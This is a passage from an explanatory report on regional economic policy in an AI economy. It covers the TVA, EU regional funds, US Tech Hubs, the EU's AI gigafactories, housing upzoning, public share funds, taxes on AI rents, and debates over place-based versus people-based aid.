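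This clustering brought a local gain but apparently not a national one. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in an area's manufacturing jobs makes its workers 2 percent more productive, everywhere in the country. Ten workers move from a city with 1,000 to a valley with 100. The valley's 100 workers each produce 2 percent more, which adds the output of two workers. The city has lost 1 percent of its jobs, so its 1,000 workers each produce 0.2 percent less, which cancels the valley's gain. Moving jobs raises national output only if clustering has a stronger effect in the place that receives them, and Kline and Moretti found that in manufacturing the effect was about equally strong everywhere.

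The TVA's dams and roads raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 percent. The researchers estimate benefits of $23.8 billion to $36.5 billion, against costs of $17.3 billion. This estimate depends on their model of the labour market, which also implies that the region will eventually return to where it would have been without the TVA. They warn that technology clusters may behave differently from factories.

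### European regional funds

The European Union has budgeted roughly €390 billion for its regional funds from 2021 to 2027. The largest grants go to regions whose GDP per person is below 75 percent of the EU average. This cut-off helps researchers measure the grants' effects, because a region at 74 percent is much like one at 76 percent but gets far more money.

Using this comparison, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2010) found in *Going NUTS* that GDP per person grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in the regions that got the largest grants. Each euro of grants brought about €1.20 of extra output. Employment did not clearly rise, so the grants raised productivity without creating many jobs.

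The effects varied widely between regions. In *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers* (2013), the same economists found that only about 30 percent of the regions, those with better-educated workers and better government, turned the grants into faster growth. In 2018 they reported that regions that lost eligibility grew more slowly afterward, so some of the gain had lasted only as long as the grants.

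### Growth centres and Tech Hubs

Atkinson, Muro and Whiton (2019) calculated in *The Case for Growth Centers* that five cities, including Boston, San Francisco and Seattle, had accounted for 90 percent of the growth in the United States' most innovative industries between 2005 and 2017. They proposed that the country concentrate its help on eight to ten other cities, giving each up to $700 million a year for research over ten years. With tax breaks and other support, the plan would cost about $100 billion. A city that already has a good university and some technology firms might then become large enough to keep growing without help.

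In 2022 Congress adopted a smaller version of the growth-centre plan, called Tech Hubs. According to *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*, a page from the Economic Development Administration, which runs the programme, Congress authorised $10 billion over five years but had provided only a little over $800 million by July 2026. The agency designated 31 hubs and in 2024 awarded 12 of them a total of $504 million. That averages $42 million each for up to five years, or about $8 million a year, roughly an eightieth of what the plan proposed.

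Politics also slowed the programme. The outgoing Biden administration announced six more awards, but the Commerce Department under President Trump reopened the competition, arguing that the process had been rushed and unfair. EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) names six winners, whose work includes quantum components around Illinois, critical minerals in Missouri and forest products in Maine. Congress set aside only $41 million for the programme in the 2026 budget, according to the advocacy group America Achieves (2026).

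The Build Back Better Regional Challenge, a slightly older American programme, split nearly $1 billion between 21 regional coalitions (Hujber). According to Wink's *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history* (2026), 11 of them have built permanent organisations and four have won further federal awards. The first grants run out in spring 2027. One coalition leader had promised to use a single grant to change the racial makeup of the region's workforce, expand training across the state, achieve a scientific breakthrough and help local start-ups.

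The NSF put $135 million into nine regional "engines" in 2024. The Engine's *Measurable Progress. Lasting Impact*, from a partner in the programme, reports that companies, charities and states invested $1.4 billion alongside it. Some of that investment would probably have come anyway, a problem that also affects claims for data-centre tax relief. None of these figures measures whether residents earn more. The TVA's manufacturing gains came after two decades of much larger subsidies, so two years of small grants are unlikely to have changed a region's wages.

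The programmes have at least survived a change of government, though many of the lawmakers who passed them have left Congress (Wink, 2026, *The CHIPS and Science coalition is mostly gone. Its programs are not*).

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU plans to spread its largest AI data centres across countries. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, invites bids for up to seven sites in at least seven countries. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing bids for the largest sites.

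The headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which governments might provide up to €10 billion. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. A further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Governments promise to buy computing time once a site opens, rather than paying for construction. The EU's promise covers at most 17 percent of the cost of the computers. For €4 billion of computers, that would be €680 million, and an equal sum from member states would bring the public guarantee to about a third of the cost.

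By late 2026 the plan had delivered no computing capacity. In November the organisers moved the deadline for some bids to February 2027 because several countries had not finished approving their share of the funding, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Even on the original schedule, the sites might not have opened until 2028.

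Users in all participating countries will be able to buy the computing time, so a host region gets little advantage beyond the building work, some taxes and a few permanent jobs. Open Future also doubts that European customers will use all the sites' capacity. The rules let large foreign cloud companies become major customers, although the plan is partly meant to reduce dependence on them.

### Mobility: more homes in successful cities

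Expensive housing in rich states kept low earners from moving there, which probably slowed the convergence of incomes between states. Suppose a worker earns 500 a week in a small town and pays 100 in rent, while the same job in a big city pays 640 and rent there is 300. After rent, the worker has 400 in the town but would have only 340 in the city. If new homes brought the city's rent down to 200, the worker would have 440 there and would gain 40 a week by moving.

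Changing planning rules costs a government little, since private builders pay for the homes. Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016. *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) estimates that the change led to nearly 22,000 extra building permits in five years, equal to about 4 percent of the city's homes. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much building would have happened without the change, and other economists dispute that assumption.

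Existing homeowners often oppose new building, and in many countries they can block it. Where new housing does get built, young and skilled people are usually the most willing to move, so the towns they leave have fewer taxpayers for the same roads and schools. Those who stay may earn more because workers become scarcer, but only if employers stay too.

### Sharing income

Most countries already move money between regions through national taxes and benefits. Germany did so on an unusual scale after reunification in 1990. Output per person in eastern Germany rose from about 43 percent of the western level in 1991 to about 75 percent in 2018. Transfers, private investment and new institutions all contributed. Over the same period, net migration from east to west exceeded one million people. Transfers can raise a region's incomes immediately without making its economy self-sufficient.

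A public fund that owns shares gives people an income from capital without requiring them to save. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But politicians can divert the money to other uses, and in 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help cover a budget deficit.

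A fund meant to share AI's gains would do best if it bought shares early. In the earlier example of a region whose output doubled, wages fell from 60 to 40 and income from capital rose fourfold. Shares that paid 5 before AI would therefore pay 20 afterwards, enough to replace the lost wages. At a return of 4 percent, those shares would have cost 125 before AI, and they would cost 500 afterwards if share prices rose as much as profits. Even 125 is more than the region used to produce in a year, so a national fund is more realistic than a regional one. Share prices may already reflect the expected boom. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and a fund that bought at that price would gain only if AI did better than those investors expected.

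Governments could instead tax AI rents, the profits above the normal return that go to owners of scarce AI models, chips, sites or companies. Suppose a company invests 1,000, a normal return is 100 and its profits are 400. A 50 percent tax on the extra 300 raises 150 and leaves the owners 250, so the investment is still worth making. Norway taxes offshore oil this way, taking 78 percent of the profits but letting companies deduct what they invest, and it still attracts investment.

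AI profits are harder to tax than Norway's oil because an AI company can shift its patents and profits abroad, while oil fields cannot move. Some of what looks like excess profit also compensates investors for the risk that the company might have failed, so a high tax could discourage investment in new companies.

### Should governments help places or people?

Many economists would rather help poor people wherever they live than direct aid to poor areas. Money for a poor area also benefits its rich residents and landowners, and jobs there often go to outsiders. Kline and Moretti quote a 2008 review in which Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb concluded that a government's spatial policy was as likely to do harm as good.

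Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues asked which distribution of workers across American cities would benefit everyone most. Their model separates people in cognitive non-routine jobs, such as engineers, managers and doctors, from all other workers. It assumes that:

- Workers are more productive in larger cities, and cognitive workers are also more productive where they make up a larger share of the workforce.
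- If a city has many cognitive workers, each extra one is less useful to employers, especially in industries that need few of them.
- People differ in where they like to live, so some will not move for higher pay.
- Shipping goods between cities costs money.
- The government can tax or pay people according to their job and city, and must make both groups better off by the same amount.

A small example shows how hubs can raise total output. Two cities have 100 workers each, including 20 specialists. Each specialist produces 100, plus 1 for every percentage point of the local workforce who are specialists. Each therefore produces 120, and all 40 together produce 4,800. If all 40 work in one city, and each city still has 100 workers, each specialist produces 140, or 5,600 in total. The extra 800 is enough to pay each of the other 160 workers 5.

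Specialists choosing a city consider their own pay, not how much they help their colleagues, so they cluster too little. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues estimate in a 2020 draft that a cognitive worker is worth 79 percent more to society than their pay reflects. The best policy would therefore raise the share of cognitive workers in the largest cities.

The policy would also make those cities smaller. Other workers would get incentives to move to smaller cities, which would grow by expanding their existing industries. In the draft, each of these other workers receives a basic payment of $16,872, in 2015 dollars, and each cognitive worker pays $15,255, before adjustments for the city they live in. The researchers compare the payment to a universal basic income. The policy would therefore support smaller cities while discouraging them from trying to become the next Silicon Valley.

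The United States has moved towards this distribution of workers since 1980, but without the payments. Part of the change came from scarce housing in the leading cities, which drove out other workers and, in the model, made people worse off, so a hub does not necessarily help everyone.

A follow-up paper, *Local Industrial Policy and Sectoral Hubs* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman, 2021), examined industries separately. National hubs in coastal cities worked best for services that firms can sell at a distance, such as consulting, while smaller regional hubs worked best for health and education. Manufacturing did best in smaller towns.

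People who favour new centres have several replies.

**The payments may never come.** They would cost about $17 billion a year for every million workers who received them, over 20 times what Congress has given Tech Hubs in total. Voters in the hubs could also repeal them later, more easily than they could close a laboratory or a university department.

Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018) argue in *Jobs for the Heartland* that hiring subsidies do more good in places where many people are out of work, because more of those hired would otherwise have been jobless. Glaeser had been one of the best-known critics of place-based policy. The argument supports hiring subsidies more than research centres, since few jobless factory workers can take a job in a laboratory.

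**Public money can make new places productive.** The model takes much of each city's advantage as given, but government research spending may change it. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that places which won more American research contracts during the Second World War were still producing more patents decades later. But many of those contracts went to places already strong in research, so the finding is also evidence that such spending can reinforce existing hubs.

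The two sides' proposals overlap. Eight or ten growth centres would still be hubs, and the hub policy also sends people and money to small cities. The two sides disagree about whether an extra researcher would add more to a mid-sized city than to San Francisco. Kline and Moretti's result for factories suggests it would not, but nobody has measured this well for AI research.

### If AI comes to do most work

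Many of these policies help places by helping residents earn wages. They would lose much of their value if AI did most paid work, while policies that share income from capital would become more important.

| Policy | If AI mostly helps people work | If AI does most paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband and AI access | Raises pay where people have the skills | Still makes services cheaper and better |
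| Training and help for small firms | Raises pay if the skills stay useful | Helps few people earn more, though firms' owners may gain |
| New centres | Can bring better jobs | Bring output and taxes, but few wages |
| More homes in rich cities | Opens better-paid jobs to more people | Helps mainly people who want to live there |
| Transfers between regions | Top up low wages | Pay for much of what residents buy |
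| Public funds that own shares | Add a little to wages | Become a main source of income |
| Taxes on AI rents | Raise modest sums | Pay for most transfers |

The gigafactories would create few jobs, but they might still keep more value locally than that implies, because governments would hold rights to computing time. If computing power did most of the economy's work, those rights would resemble a share in the workforce. But governments are guaranteed only a modest share of the computing time, and the contracts would eventually end.

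The case for hubs of cognitive work depends on people making one another more productive, so it would no longer hold if AI did that work. The payments to other workers would still be useful, but the government would have to fund them by taxing the owners of AI instead of engineers and managers.
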